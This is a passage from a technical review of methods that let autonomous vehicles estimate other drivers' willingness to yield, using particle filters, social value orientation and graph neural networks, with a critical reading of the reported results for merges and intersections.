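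The planners also had the advantage of knowing the formulas that the other drivers followed and the range of each parameter, so only the individual values were hidden. A later section covers tests in which the planner's model was wrong. Sunberg and Kochenderfer acknowledge that they left out changing driver intentions, and they expect that planning around intentions would be even more powerful.

### Merging where crashes can happen

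*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulator in which collisions are possible. The scenario is a merge from a ramp, again not an intersection, but the hidden quantity is close to willingness to yield. Traffic moves at about 5 metres per second with gaps that can be under 2 metres, so the ego vehicle often cannot merge unless another driver makes room.

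Each driver has a cooperation level between 0 and 1. The driver makes room if the merging car would reach the merge point in less than the driver's own time multiplied by that level. At 0.5, for example, the merging car must get there in less than half the driver's time. At 0, the driver ignores the merging car until it is in the lane.

Bouton and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 scenarios. A tree-search planner that knew every driver's cooperation level had no collisions. Three versions that assumed the same level for everyone (0 for no cooperation, 0.5, or 1 for full cooperation) all had collision rates well above 1%. Assuming full cooperation gave the fastest merges, while assuming none gave the slowest merges and the most timeouts.

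The differences were smaller among neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. A network that received only positions and speeds collided in 2% of merging scenarios. Networks that also received the true cooperation levels or a belief about them collided in about 0.6%.

Bouton and colleagues suggest that the first network had learned to infer some of the drivers' cooperativeness from their positions and speeds. If so, the value of a separate estimate depends on how much the policy can infer without one. The estimate still helped here, and using the belief worked about as well as using the true trait. But a 0.6% collision rate means one crash in about 170 merges, and Bouton and colleagues conclude that the networks would need an additional safety mechanism before anyone used them. Training penalised a collision only as much as it rewarded a completed merge, which discouraged crashes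 less than a designer of a real car would want.

### A comparison at uncontrolled intersections

Tiwari and colleagues' comparison of four planners, introduced earlier, uses four-way uncontrolled intersections. The planners advise a human driver to stop, yield or go, as part of a proposed driver-assistance system. Up to three other vehicles arrive at random times, pedestrians sometimes appear, and the sensors are noisy and sometimes blocked. In the hostile scenarios, vehicles are more likely to arrive at the same time or fail to stop.

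The fixed-rule planner gives priority to pedestrians, then to whoever arrived first, then to the vehicle on the right in a tie. The other three planners are QMDP, POMCP (which POMCPOW extends) and DESPOT, which looks ahead over a small set of sampled futures, here 32.

| | Fixed rules | QMDP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct action | 61.7% | 78.3% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| Avoided a collision | 61.7% | 93.3% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
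| Vehicles that crossed without unnecessary delay | 40.0% | 35.0% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time to clear the intersection | 1.04 s | 0.50 s | 0.77 s | 0.57 s |

POMCP chose the correct action less often than QMDP and DESPOT but had the fewest collisions, so its mistakes must have been less dangerous. QMDP did as well as DESPOT on collisions despite its cruder assumption about the future.

The evidence for these rankings is weak. A rate of 93.3% means no collision in 56 of the 60 scenarios, and POMCP avoided collisions in about three more. Its collision-free rate is 98.9% in the table of results but 97.5% in the text, and neither is possible if each scenario was run once. The computing times also conflict. The table lists about 0.02 seconds per decision for all four planners, while the text lists 0.001 to 0.002 seconds for the fixed rules and QMDP and 0.03 to 0.05 seconds for POMCP.

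The advantage of all three belief-based planners over the fixed rules is too large for such discrepancies to explain. But the hidden information in Tiwari and colleagues' POMDP is mainly the order in which vehicles arrived and whether pedestrians are in the way. Rule-breaking occurs only as an occasional random event, so drivers have no lasting trait for a planner to infer. The comparison therefore supports planning under uncertainty at intersections, but the evidence that knowing a driver's disposition helps comes from the freeway and merging studies.

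## Estimating willingness to yield from a model of the driver's choices

A driver model such as the IDM predicts behaviour from hidden parameters. Estimation works backwards, from observed behaviour to the parameters that could have produced it. Bayes' rule is easy to apply when there are only two traits to compare. With many parameters, the calculation soon becomes too large because it has to cover every combination. Ten possible values for each of eight parameters give 100 million combinations per driver.

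### Particle filters

A particle filter replaces the full set of combinations with a few thousand guesses, called particles. Each particle is a complete set of parameters for one driver. The filter repeats three steps:

1. Run the driver model with each particle's parameters, plus some random noise, to predict the car's next move.
2. Compare each prediction with what the car did, and give more weight to the particles that came closer.
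3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

The share of particles near a given value is the ego vehicle's belief in that value.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran a separate filter for every car near the ego vehicle, with 5,000 particles when estimating all eight parameters and 2,000 when estimating only a single aggressiveness value. A particle's weight depends on the difference between the observed speed *v* and the predicted speed *v̂*:

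$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{2\,|v - \hat v|}{a_{\max}}\right)$$

For a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s², a particle gets a weight of 0.5 if its predicted speed is wrong by 0.35 m/s, and zero if it is wrong by 0.7 m/s or more. If the particle also predicts the wrong lane, the filter multiplies its weight by 0.05.

After many rounds of resampling, nearly all the particles may be copies of a few early guesses, and the filter can't reach a value that no particle has. To prevent this, *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel and colleagues, 2022) randomly shifts each particle's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by −0.05, 0 or 0.05 at every step.

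*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) mentions the extended Kalman filter as an alternative to particle filters for fitting the IDM while driving. The extended Kalman filter needs less computation, but it represents the belief about the driver as a single bell curve, which is a poor description of a driver who will either make room or ignore the ego vehicle, with little in between.

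*Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) applied a particle filter to recorded drivers from NGSIM and from HighD, a set of trajectories from German highways. The particles converged, and the estimated desired speeds were higher on average in HighD than in NGSIM, as expected. But the filter estimated only desired speed and a measure of randomness, neither of which indicates whether a driver will yield.

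### What one act of yielding reveals

Kruse and colleagues estimated something much closer to willingness to yield, the cooperation level in Bouton and colleagues' model of freeway merging. This level sets how much earlier than the driver a merging car must be due to arrive before the driver makes room for it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 3 seconds from the merge point, the other driver is 5 seconds away, and the driver makes room. The driver's level must then be above 3/5, or 0.6, but any level between 0.6 and 1 would produce the same behaviour. If all levels were equally likely beforehand, all those above 0.6 are equally likely now. If the ego vehicle had instead been 4.5 seconds away, only a driver with a level above 0.9 would have made room. The chance that this driver's level is that high is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, up from 10% before the observation. Seeing a driver yield in an easy case is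 therefore only limited evidence that they would yield in a harder one. Kruse and colleagues give the same reason for their estimates not settling exactly on the true level.

The estimator was tested in 250 simulated merges with a fully cooperative driver and 250 with a fully uncooperative one. The table shows how often the merges led to hard braking.

| How the ego vehicle treats the other driver | Cooperative driver | Uncooperative driver |
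|---|---|---|
| Estimates the cooperation level | 0% | 0% |
| Assumes no cooperation | 0% | 0% |
| Assumes full cooperation | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Ignores cooperation and follows a noisy IDM | 4.0% | 100% |

The planner that assumed other drivers would cooperate was dangerous, but estimating their cooperation was no safer than assuming they wouldn't cooperate. The planner that assumed no cooperation even merged faster in front of cooperative drivers, because it accelerated to get ahead of them. In this scenario the ego vehicle could always escape by speeding up. A car waiting to cross a steady stream of traffic often can't, so assuming no cooperation makes it wait longer. All the test drivers were also at one extreme of cooperativeness or the other, which made them easy to tell apart.

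### Social value orientation

A cooperation level describes when a driver yields but not why. Social value orientation (SVO) comes from social psychology, where researchers measure how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used it to explain yielding as a choice. Each driver picks the path with the highest utility:

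$$U = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

The angle φ sets how much weight a driver gives to the other driver's reward. At 0° the driver is egoistic and considers only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weights both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and considers only the other's. At a negative angle, the driver gains from the other's loss. According to the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic (egoistic).

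Take a left turn with invented rewards. An oncoming driver can carry on, which is worth 0 to both drivers because the ego vehicle simply keeps waiting. Or the driver can brake, which costs the driver 2 in lost time and gains the ego vehicle 4. Braking is the better choice when

$$-2\cos\varphi + 4\sin\varphi > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \tan\varphi > \tfrac{2}{4}$$

The driver therefore begins to yield at an angle of about 26.6°. In general, the tangent of the threshold angle is what the driver loses by yielding divided by what the ego vehicle gains.

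People are less consistent than this rule implies. Models commonly allow for this by making the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its utility, as Schwarting and colleagues do. In the example, the chance of yielding is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)), where *U* is the utility of braking.

| Angle | Orientation | Utility of braking | Chance of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | competitive | −4.24 | 1% |
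| 0° | egoistic | −2.00 | 12% |
| 26.6° | at the threshold | 0 | 50% |
| 45° | prosocial | 1.41 | 80% |
| 90° | altruistic | 4.00 | 98% |

To estimate the angle, the ego vehicle predicts the path that a driver with each candidate angle would take and compares it with the path the driver took. One of Schwarting and colleagues' two scoring methods uses a bell-shaped function of the distance *d* between the two paths:

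$$\text{score}(\varphi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(\varphi)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Suppose an egoistic driver would cover 10 metres in the next second, a prosocial driver would cover 8.5, and the observed car covers 8.8. If the width *s* is 0.5 metres, this observation is about 15 times as likely for a prosocial driver as for an egoistic one, so a 50% belief that the driver is prosocial rises to 94%. If *s* is 1 metre, it rises to only 66%. The designer's choice of width therefore affects the confidence of the estimate, which matters a great deal when crashes carry a heavy penalty.

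The predictions require game theory, since each driver's best path depends on what the other does. Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. They learn the reward functions from NGSIM by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the recorded driving close to optimal.

### The test on recorded merges

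Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 recorded merges from a ramp onto a congested US freeway. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline that treats other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no interaction | 1.000 |
| Game in which every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
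| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated online | 0.753 |

The game alone reduced the squared error by about 5%, and the estimated angle accounted for most of the rest of the 25% reduction. A 25% reduction in squared error means the typical error in metres fell by about 13%. The rewards came from the same dataset as the test, so the result does not show that they would suit another road.

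The online estimate did better than the best fixed angle, even though the researchers chose that angle separately for each merge. If the angle were a stable trait, letting it vary should have helped little. In one recorded merge, the estimate for the driver in the main lane was egoistic at 2 seconds, became more prosocial by 5 seconds as the driver dropped back, and returned to egoistic after the other car had merged. This change within a single merge looks more like what this report calls an intention than a trait.

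Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, and the difference was statistically significant. Someone whose lane is ending has to push in but may look considerate a minute later in the main lane, so the difference need not mean that competitive people merge more often.

The angle can also be inferred only while the driver's actions affect the other car. Otherwise, *r*<sub>other</sub> is the same for every path the driver might take, so the angle has no influence on the choice. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was uncertain and inaccurate at first, converged on the true value while the two cars were competing for the same space, and drifted away afterwards. A driver approaching an intersection therefore reveals little about their SVO until the ego vehicle's progress depends on them.

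Schwarting and colleagues simulated the left turn. The ego vehicle waits while two egoistic drivers pass, then turns when a third, altruistic driver slows down and opens a gap. They present this as an illustration and give no collision or completion rates. Their evidence from real drivers concerns predicting paths in freeway merges, so it does not show that estimating SVO makes left turns safer.

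A more recent method, *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025), keeps the SVO angle but replaces the game with a diffusion model, a neural network that produces possible future paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. The method maintains a belief about each driver's SVO and passes it to the network. The network also receives the ego vehicle's planned path, so its forecasts can depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do. *SocialTraj* predicted paths better than earlier methods on the NGSIM and HighD datasets. It assumes that SVO stays constant during a short interaction, although SVO changed within three seconds in the recorded merge.

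### An SVO angle computed from two speeds

*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses SVO to estimate the probability that a driver will yield to a lane change. Its Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities, combines the other car's SVO angle with its distance, speed and acceleration relative to the ego vehicle. The network learns how each quantity is distributed among drivers who yield and among drivers who pass, then applies Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of yielding. This probability becomes an extra input to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action.

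The training data contain 2,196 frames from 36 lane changes on a US freeway, in which 16 drivers yielded and 20 passed. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is much closer to 36. Wang and colleagues labelled each case partly by which car went first and partly by its SVO scores, so their finding that yielding drivers had more prosocial SVO angles is partly circular.

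They tested the policy in 5,000 simulated lane changes, in the same scenario as in training.

| Policy | Collisions | Completed lane changes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 16.74% | 83.10% | 26.58 m/s |
| Dueling DQN, the best alternative | 14.84% | 84.76% | 26.92 m/s |
| DQN with the yielding probability | 7.52% | 92.02% | 26.20 m/s |

Using the yielding probability cut the plain DQN's collision rate by more than half and barely reduced speed, though the best policy still crashed in about one of every 13 attempts. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that used only distance, speed and acceleration, so it is unknown how much SVO contributed. The simulated drivers follow the IDM and MOBIL, so they have no SVO to detect.

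There is a more basic problem with the angle. Wang and colleagues calculate it from how far each car moves between two consecutive moments:

$$\varphi = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{distance moved by the ego vehicle}}{\text{distance moved by the other car}}\right)$$

Over the same short interval, this is the ratio of the two speeds. In two of their simulated examples, the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second. A driver who will yield approaches at 42 metres per second in one, and a driver who will not yield approaches at 40 in the other. The formula gives initial angles of 35.5° for the first driver and 36.9° for the second, so the driver who will yield looks slightly more selfish.

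A lorry that can only reach 20 metres per second would get an angle of 56° and count as more than prosocial, even if its driver had never noticed the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle can also raise another driver's angle by speeding up. In psychology experiments, a ratio of rewards can reveal a preference because the participant decides how much each person gets, but a driver does not control how far the ego vehicle moves.

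The measure would fail at an intersection while the ego vehicle is stationary, because the numerator is then zero and every moving driver gets an angle of 0°, whether or not they are about to stop. So this angle does not measure a preference. It may still help predict yielding, because a driver who slows down relative to the ego vehicle is often making room, but relative speed is already one of the network's inputs.

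Using both may even make the estimate worse. The network multiplies the evidence from its four inputs as if the inputs were independent for a given intention. If the cars' speeds favour "pass" by 4 to 1 and the network counts that evidence twice, the odds become 16 to 1, and the estimated probability rises from 80% to 94% without any new information.

### Drivers who reason about each other

SVO explains yielding by concern for others, but a selfish driver may also yield to avoid a crash. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys models in which drivers differ in some hidden way other than their concern for others.

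In level-*k* models, drivers differ in how deeply they reason about each other. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule, a level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, and a level-2 driver chooses the best response to a level-1 driver. Suppose the fixed rule is to keep going. A level-1 driver expects the ego vehicle to keep going and therefore yields. A level-2 driver expects the ego vehicle to yield and therefore keeps going. The ego vehicle can maintain a belief about a driver's level and update it from the driver's acceleration. According to Lin and Tian, people rarely reason beyond level 2 or 3, so there are few levels to consider. The predictions depend on the fixed rule, and those for levels 1 and 2 would be reversed if level-0 drivers always stopped.

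The difference between the two explanations matters if the ego vehicle hesitates. A prosocial driver who brakes to let it in will probably keep yielding, but a driver who brakes only out of fear that it will pull out has good reason to speed up again once it is clearly waiting. An estimator that models only SVO would infer the same SVO from the first moments of braking in both cases.

Other models in the survey change the order of decisions or the way drivers evaluate outcomes. In a Stackelberg game, one driver commits to a move and the other responds. This suits a car that has already started to turn better than two cars that arrive together with no clear leader. Quantal response models assume that drivers usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Models based on prospect theory give losses more weight than equal gains and exaggerate small risks, so a driver may refuse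 a safe gap.

All these models can produce yielding behavior, and a few seconds of driving will seldom show which one is right. They also take time to solve, and Lin and Tian note that inferring SVO accurately in real time is demanding.

### When the model cannot express what the driver did

The main objection to inferring traits from an explicit model is that the estimator can only use explanations the model contains. If the real reason for a driver's behaviour is missing from the model, the estimator attributes the behaviour to whatever trait fits best.

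In the left-turn example, suppose a prosocial driver with an angle of 45° is late for work, so the penalty for braking is 6 instead of 2. The threshold rises from 26.6° to 56.3°, and the driver does not yield. An ego vehicle that still uses a penalty of 2 will estimate the driver's angle as below 26.6°, making the driver seem more selfish than they are. The UK survey described earlier suggests that this error would be common, since being in a rush greatly reduced people's stated willingness to give way.

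Rescaling the probabilities can hide the error. Suppose the egoistic prediction is wrong by 5 metres and the prosocial one by 6. Both predictions are poor, but with a width of 0.5 metres the scoring formula gives "egoistic" a score more than 3 billion times higher. After rescaling, the ego vehicle is almost certain that the driver is egoistic. A sensible safeguard is to check how well the best candidate fits before trusting the rescaled result.

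*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two objections to SVO. The first is that a single angle does not distinguish selfish drivers, who care a lot about themselves and little about others, from reckless drivers, who care little about either. The angle represents the ratio of the two concerns but not their strength. This matters for safety because a selfish driver will brake to avoid being hurt and a reckless one may not. The second objection is that drivers generally cannot see each other's goals, so they can consider another person's safety and comfort but not where that person is trying to go.

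A wrong explanation of a driver's behavior can still give the right prediction. If the ego vehicle takes the late driver to be selfish, it will correctly wait, since that driver is not going to yield. The prediction can fail when circumstances change. If traffic ahead of the late driver stops, yielding no longer delays them, and they may wave the ego vehicle through while it still treats them as selfish. Wrongly taking a driver to be considerate is more dangerous, because a driver who slowed down to read a street sign may then accelerate into the turning car.

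Another reply is to add the missing reasons to the model. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates SVO together with each driver's personal goals. This is a different team from the one that built the intersection simulator. A driver may care about keeping a safe distance, saving time, avoiding effort, or some mixture of these. The model has 22 possible driver types: seven mixtures for each of three SVO categories, plus a purely altruistic driver whose own goals don't matter. It also assumes that drivers don't know what others want and give equal weight to all three goals when considering others' interests, which partly answers the second objection in *SocialDriveGen*.

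With a richer model, the ego vehicle learns less from each observation. In the left-turn example, suppose drivers are equally likely to have an angle of 15° or 45°, and equally likely to face a cost of 2 or 6. Only the 45° driver with a cost of 2 yields. If the ego vehicle ignored hurry and assumed a cost of 2, one refusal would make it certain that the driver's angle was 15°. If its model includes both costs, the probability of a 15° angle after one refusal is only two thirds. This estimate better reflects the uncertainty about why the driver refused, and it allows for the driver to behave differently once the hurry has passed.

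Li, Liu and colleagues tested their model on 6,774 recorded highway trajectories. Its average error was below 4 metres for forecasts up to 9 seconds ahead, and longer observation reduced the largest errors. These figures cover highway driving in general, so they do not measure how often the model correctly predicted yielding.

They also placed a simulated ego vehicle in 75 recorded situations where a human driver had merged onto a highway. It merged successfully every time, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. More importantly, the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react to the ego vehicle. In one case, a driver in the main lane moved over and the ego vehicle took the space, but a different car had been merging in the original recording. The test therefore shows that the planner can recognise and use an opening, but not whether any of those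 drivers would have made room for the ego vehicle.

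## Training an estimator on drivers whose traits are labelled

An estimator built on an explicit driver model can only choose among the explanations in that model. A neural network can instead learn how behaviour relates to traits from examples, as long as each example is labelled with the driver's true trait. Ma and colleagues get these labels from their simulator, which assigns every driver's trait at the start of an episode. Their estimator takes the ego vehicle's observations of the traffic so far and outputs the probability that each driver is conservative. They train it by supervised learning, comparing these probabilities with the true traits.

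For each driver, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the estimator gave to the true trait *z*, given all observations *o* up to the present:

$$L = -\log P(z \mid o_{1:t})$$

The loss is 0.11 when the estimator gives the true trait a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives it 0.1. Because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, the estimator does best on average when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If half of the drivers who behave in a certain way are conservative, the best output for that behaviour is 0.5. With enough examples, the output approaches the probability that Bayes' rule would give, without anyone having to write down the formula that drivers follow.

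The estimator and the policy train at the same time. As the policy drives, the simulator stores the observations together with the true traits, and the estimator learns from random samples of this data. It therefore trains on the kinds of situations the policy gets into. The policy receives the true traits during training and only the estimates in testing.

Ma and colleagues chose this arrangement because the policy rarely completes a turn early in training. A policy that knows which drivers are conservative reaches its first successful turn sooner and can learn what made it work. But the policy never trains with a wrong estimate, which Liu and colleagues argue makes it fragile. The next section covers that dispute.

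### How much a single gap reveals

The traits are not easy to recognise, even with labelled training data. The main early cue in Ma and colleagues' simulator is the shrinking gap to the car in front, which can be interpreted in the following ways.

| Gap, as a share of the original | Conservative drivers | Aggressive drivers | Chance that the driver is conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | none | one third | 0% |
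| 0.5 to 0.7 | two thirds | two thirds | 50% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | one third | none | 100% |

One exact reading identifies the trait with certainty for a third of all drivers. For the rest, the best guess is right half the time, so the overall share of correct guesses is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A cruder rule that classifies every driver with a reading above 0.6 as conservative is also right two-thirds of the time. But it gives the same answer for readings of 0.65 and 0.75, even though only the 0.75 reading makes the trait certain.

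Watching for longer may help, depending on whether a driver's chosen gap changes. If a driver picks one gap and keeps it, further readings only average out the sensor noise. If the driver keeps picking new gaps from the same range, three independent readings would identify the trait of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of drivers. The published description of the simulator is consistent with either case. Whether the driver yields is a much stronger cue, but the ego vehicle can observe it only after taking the risk of pushing into the lane.

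The estimator also has to calculate the ratio from the cars' positions, which requires comparing two cars to get the current gap and retaining the earlier gap.

### The graph network, step by step

Ma and colleagues designed an estimator suited to this kind of comparison. It represents the traffic as a graph, with a node for each car and a connection wherever one driver directly influences another. A driver on the main road has connections to the nearest cars in the same lane and to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle has connections to every car. The network, called STGSage, works in four steps:

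1. **One recurrent network per car.** An LSTM reads each car's position and velocity and carries forward a summary of that car's past. All the cars except the ego vehicle use the same LSTM weights, so a pattern learned from one driver applies to the others, but each car has its own summary.
2. **Messages between neighbouring cars.** Each node collects its neighbours' summaries, combines them into a message and uses the message to update its own summary. After three rounds of this, a summary also reflects cars that are not direct neighbours.
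3. **A second recurrent layer.** Another LSTM reads the updated summaries over time. It can follow changes between cars, such as a gap that closes from 10 metres to 6.
4. **A probability for each driver.** A final layer turns each car's result into the probability that its driver is conservative.

The second step uses a method called GraphSAGE. If *v* is a car's summary and *m* is the combined message from its neighbours, the update is

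$$\bar v_i = \sigma\left(W\,[\,v_i \,\|\, m_i\,]\right)$$

The double bar joins the two lists of numbers end to end, *W* is a table of learned weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Because the joined list keeps *v* and *m* separate, the network can treat the car's own motion differently from its neighbours'.

Averaging the summaries of different cars could lose important information, such as the gap between them. Suppose two cars are at 20 and 26 metres along the road, so they are 6 metres apart, ignoring their lengths. Two other cars are at 18 and 28 metres, 10 metres apart. The average position is 23 metres in both cases, so a network that received only the average could not distinguish the two gaps. Real summaries contain more than positions, but averaging them could cause a similar problem.

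Ma and colleagues compared GraphSAGE with two other ways of passing messages. Graph convolution (GCN) blends a car's summary with those of its neighbours, and graph attention (GAT) weights them by learned relevance. GraphSAGE inferred traits with 10% higher accuracy than the better alternative. They attribute this to GraphSAGE keeping the car's own summary separate, which suits a driver who reacts to others from one particular position.

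The gain over a network with no graph was larger. Ma and colleagues also trained a single LSTM that received every car's observations as one long list, with each car in a fixed place. The list contains the same information, but the LSTM has to learn separately for each place which other entries describe the car in front. The graph network's accuracy was 40% higher than the LSTM's. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the LSTM was right at most about 71% of the time, barely better than the two in three possible with one exact reading of the gap.

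### Results at the T-intersection

To add inference to a policy, Ma and colleagues trained the policy and the estimator both as separate networks and with shared parts. In the shared versions, the two used the same encoder, the part of a network that turns raw observations into useful features.

Separate inference did best. It raised the completion rate by 140% when both networks were LSTMs and by 70% when both were graph networks. Its estimates were also more accurate than those of the shared versions, by 30% for the LSTMs and 10% for the graph networks.

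These gains start from a very low base. Both separate versions finished only about 20% of turns, so the policies without inference finished at most about 8% and 12%. The best result came from a design that combined an LSTM policy with a graph network estimator.

| Policy | Estimator | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | about 8% or less, implied by the 140% gain |
| Graph network | none | about 12% or less, implied by the 70% gain |
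| LSTM | LSTM | about 20% |
| Graph network | graph network | about 20% |
| LSTM | graph network | about 30% |

These rates are rough. The last is 50% higher than the two above it, but a figure caption gives the improvement as 70%. Each setting also had only three training runs.

The two designs at 20% tied even though the graph network inferred traits far more accurately than the LSTM, so the graph network's better estimates must have made up for weaker driving. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two tasks suit different networks. Trait inference repeats the same local analysis for every driver, based on how that car behaves towards the cars around it. Driving requires a single decision from the ego vehicle's point of view, and an LSTM is less constrained in using whatever information affects that decision.

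The ego vehicle completed the turn in 30% of episodes. In most of the others, it was still waiting when time ran out because the traffic was too dense for a safe turn. When both lanes are full, it needs a conservative driver in each at about the same time, and the chance that any given pair of drivers are both conservative is only one in four.

Some of these episodes were therefore impossible, but it is unclear how many. Ma and colleagues do not report an oracle, which would have shown how much better the ego vehicle could do with perfect estimates. Their experiment shows that inference helps a great deal in this traffic, but not whether the remaining failures come from bad estimates, a poor policy or a lack of openings.

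### Five ways to join the estimator to the policy

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to a four-way intersection and included an oracle. Their ego vehicle starts from the side road and has 25 seconds to turn left. The estimator now gives two probabilities for each driver, one for the trait and one for the intention to yield.

Cars facing the ego vehicle from the opposite side road complicate the turn. An aggressive driver there sets off whenever a conservative driver approaches on the main road, competing with the ego vehicle for the same opening, while a conservative driver waits until the ego vehicle has finished. Pedestrians sometimes help by holding up main-road traffic, but they make the task harder overall. When Li and colleagues removed them, every method completed more turns and finished them faster.

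The cues also differ. Nine in ten main-road drivers are either conservative and willing to yield or aggressive and unwilling, and half of each group's range of minimum distances overlaps with the other's. If these were the only two groups, knowing the exact minimum distance would be enough to identify the group of half the drivers, compared with a third for the gap at the T-intersection. Desired speed is another cue, but the estimator can't observe either quantity and must infer both from how the car moves.

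Li and colleagues kept the basic structure of the graph network, with a recurrent layer before and after the message passing. They used separate LSTMs for the ego vehicle, other vehicles and pedestrians, and connected every road user to every other. Each pair has a connection in each direction because influence is often one-sided. For example, a car that brakes affects the driver behind it much more than the driver in front.

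With so many connections, the network needs a way to pick out the important ones. Li and colleagues chose graph attention, which calculates a relevance score *s* for each neighbour and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If three neighbours have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the most relevant one gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. The car's new summary is based on the weighted total.

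The choice of message passing mattered little this time. Graph attention did best, but not significantly better than GraphSAGE or graph convolution. This may be because Li and colleagues' encoder combines the outputs of its two recurrent layers before making any estimate. The car's own history therefore reaches the final step with any kind of message passing, which would remove the advantage that Ma and colleagues attributed to GraphSAGE.

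The main comparison covered five ways of connecting the estimator to the policy. In all five, the policy received inferred traits and intentions during testing.

| Configuration | Encoder | What the policy receives in training | How the networks learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | separate | true traits and intentions | separate losses |
| (b) | shared | true traits and intentions | separate losses |
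| (c) | separate | inferred traits and intentions | separate losses |
| (d) | shared | inferred traits and intentions | separate losses |
| (e) | shared | true traits and intentions | one combined loss |

All five configurations did better than a policy without inference in 1,000 test scenarios, but worse than the oracle. Configuration (a), which is Ma and colleagues' arrangement, did best of the five, with an average completion rate 76.9% higher than that of the policy without inference. Since (a) cannot have completed more than 100% of its turns, the policy without inference completed at most 57%.

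Separate encoders did better in both direct comparisons. Configuration (a) completed more turns than (b) and inferred traits and intentions more accurately, and (c) had the same advantages over (d). Giving the policy the true labels in training also helped. Configuration (a) completed more turns than (c), although their estimators were about equally accurate. Configuration (e) was only slightly better than having no estimator, and its estimates were much less accurate than those of the others.

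Replacing the graph-based encoder in (a) with a shared LSTM that processed each road user individually also greatly lowered the completion rate and the accuracy. This agrees with the result at the T-intersection. A car's past movement alone is not enough to infer its driver's trait, because the same movement can mean different things depending on the cars around it.

### Why separate networks do better

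A shared encoder has to serve two tasks that need different features. The estimator needs features that describe how every driver interacts with nearby cars, including cars that will never affect the turn. The policy doesn't need information about those cars, but it needs detail about the gap available to the ego vehicle.

The conflict appears in the training updates. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the change in every weight that would alter the loss fastest. In configuration (e), a weight *w* in the shared encoder changes by

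$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{estimator}}\right)$$

where η sets the size of the step and λ sets how much the estimator's loss counts. Suppose that a better estimate requires raising a weight by 1 and the policy's loss calls for lowering it by 0.5. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the net change is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the estimate gets worse.

The policy's gradient is also noisier than the estimator's. It depends on how whole episodes turned out, and a good decision may be followed by an unrelated collision. The estimator's gradient comes from labels that are always right. With λ at 0.1, the policy's gradient can easily outweigh the estimator's, which would explain why (e) produced such poor estimates. Ma and colleagues also used 0.1, so a combined loss might do better in both simulators with a different weight.

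At the T-intersection, the advantage of separate networks was not due to their size, because Ma and colleagues gave every design about 20,000 adjustable weights in total. Their LSTMs had 28 hidden units each when the tasks were separate and 48 in the shared versions. Li and colleagues describe no such adjustment, so in their comparison the separate networks may also have benefited from having more weights.

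Separating driving from inference also lets each task use the kind of network that suits it. The best design at the T-intersection used an LSTM for driving and a graph network for inference, which would be impossible with a shared encoder.

Sharing an encoder is not always harmful, however. In Li and colleagues' full system, the estimator shares its encoder with the path predictor, which improves the estimates because both rely on the same cues. The system also includes interactivity scores, which a later section explains. In a simplified T-intersection where conservative drivers always yield and aggressive drivers never do, the full system did much better than Ma and colleagues' method on every measure.

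### Labels from recorded traffic

Both methods depend on trait labels, which are available in simulation but not in real traffic. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. Liu and colleagues write that most real driving datasets have no trait labels and that creating them is expensive. People and cultures also differ in what they consider aggressive, so labels assigned by hand would probably be inconsistent.

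An algorithm can provide the labels by sorting drivers into groups. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to lane changes on a US freeway. A clustering algorithm used the average, maximum and variability of each recorded driver's speed and acceleration to divide the drivers into three groups, labelled "aggressive", "normal" and "conservative". A neural network then learned to predict these labels.

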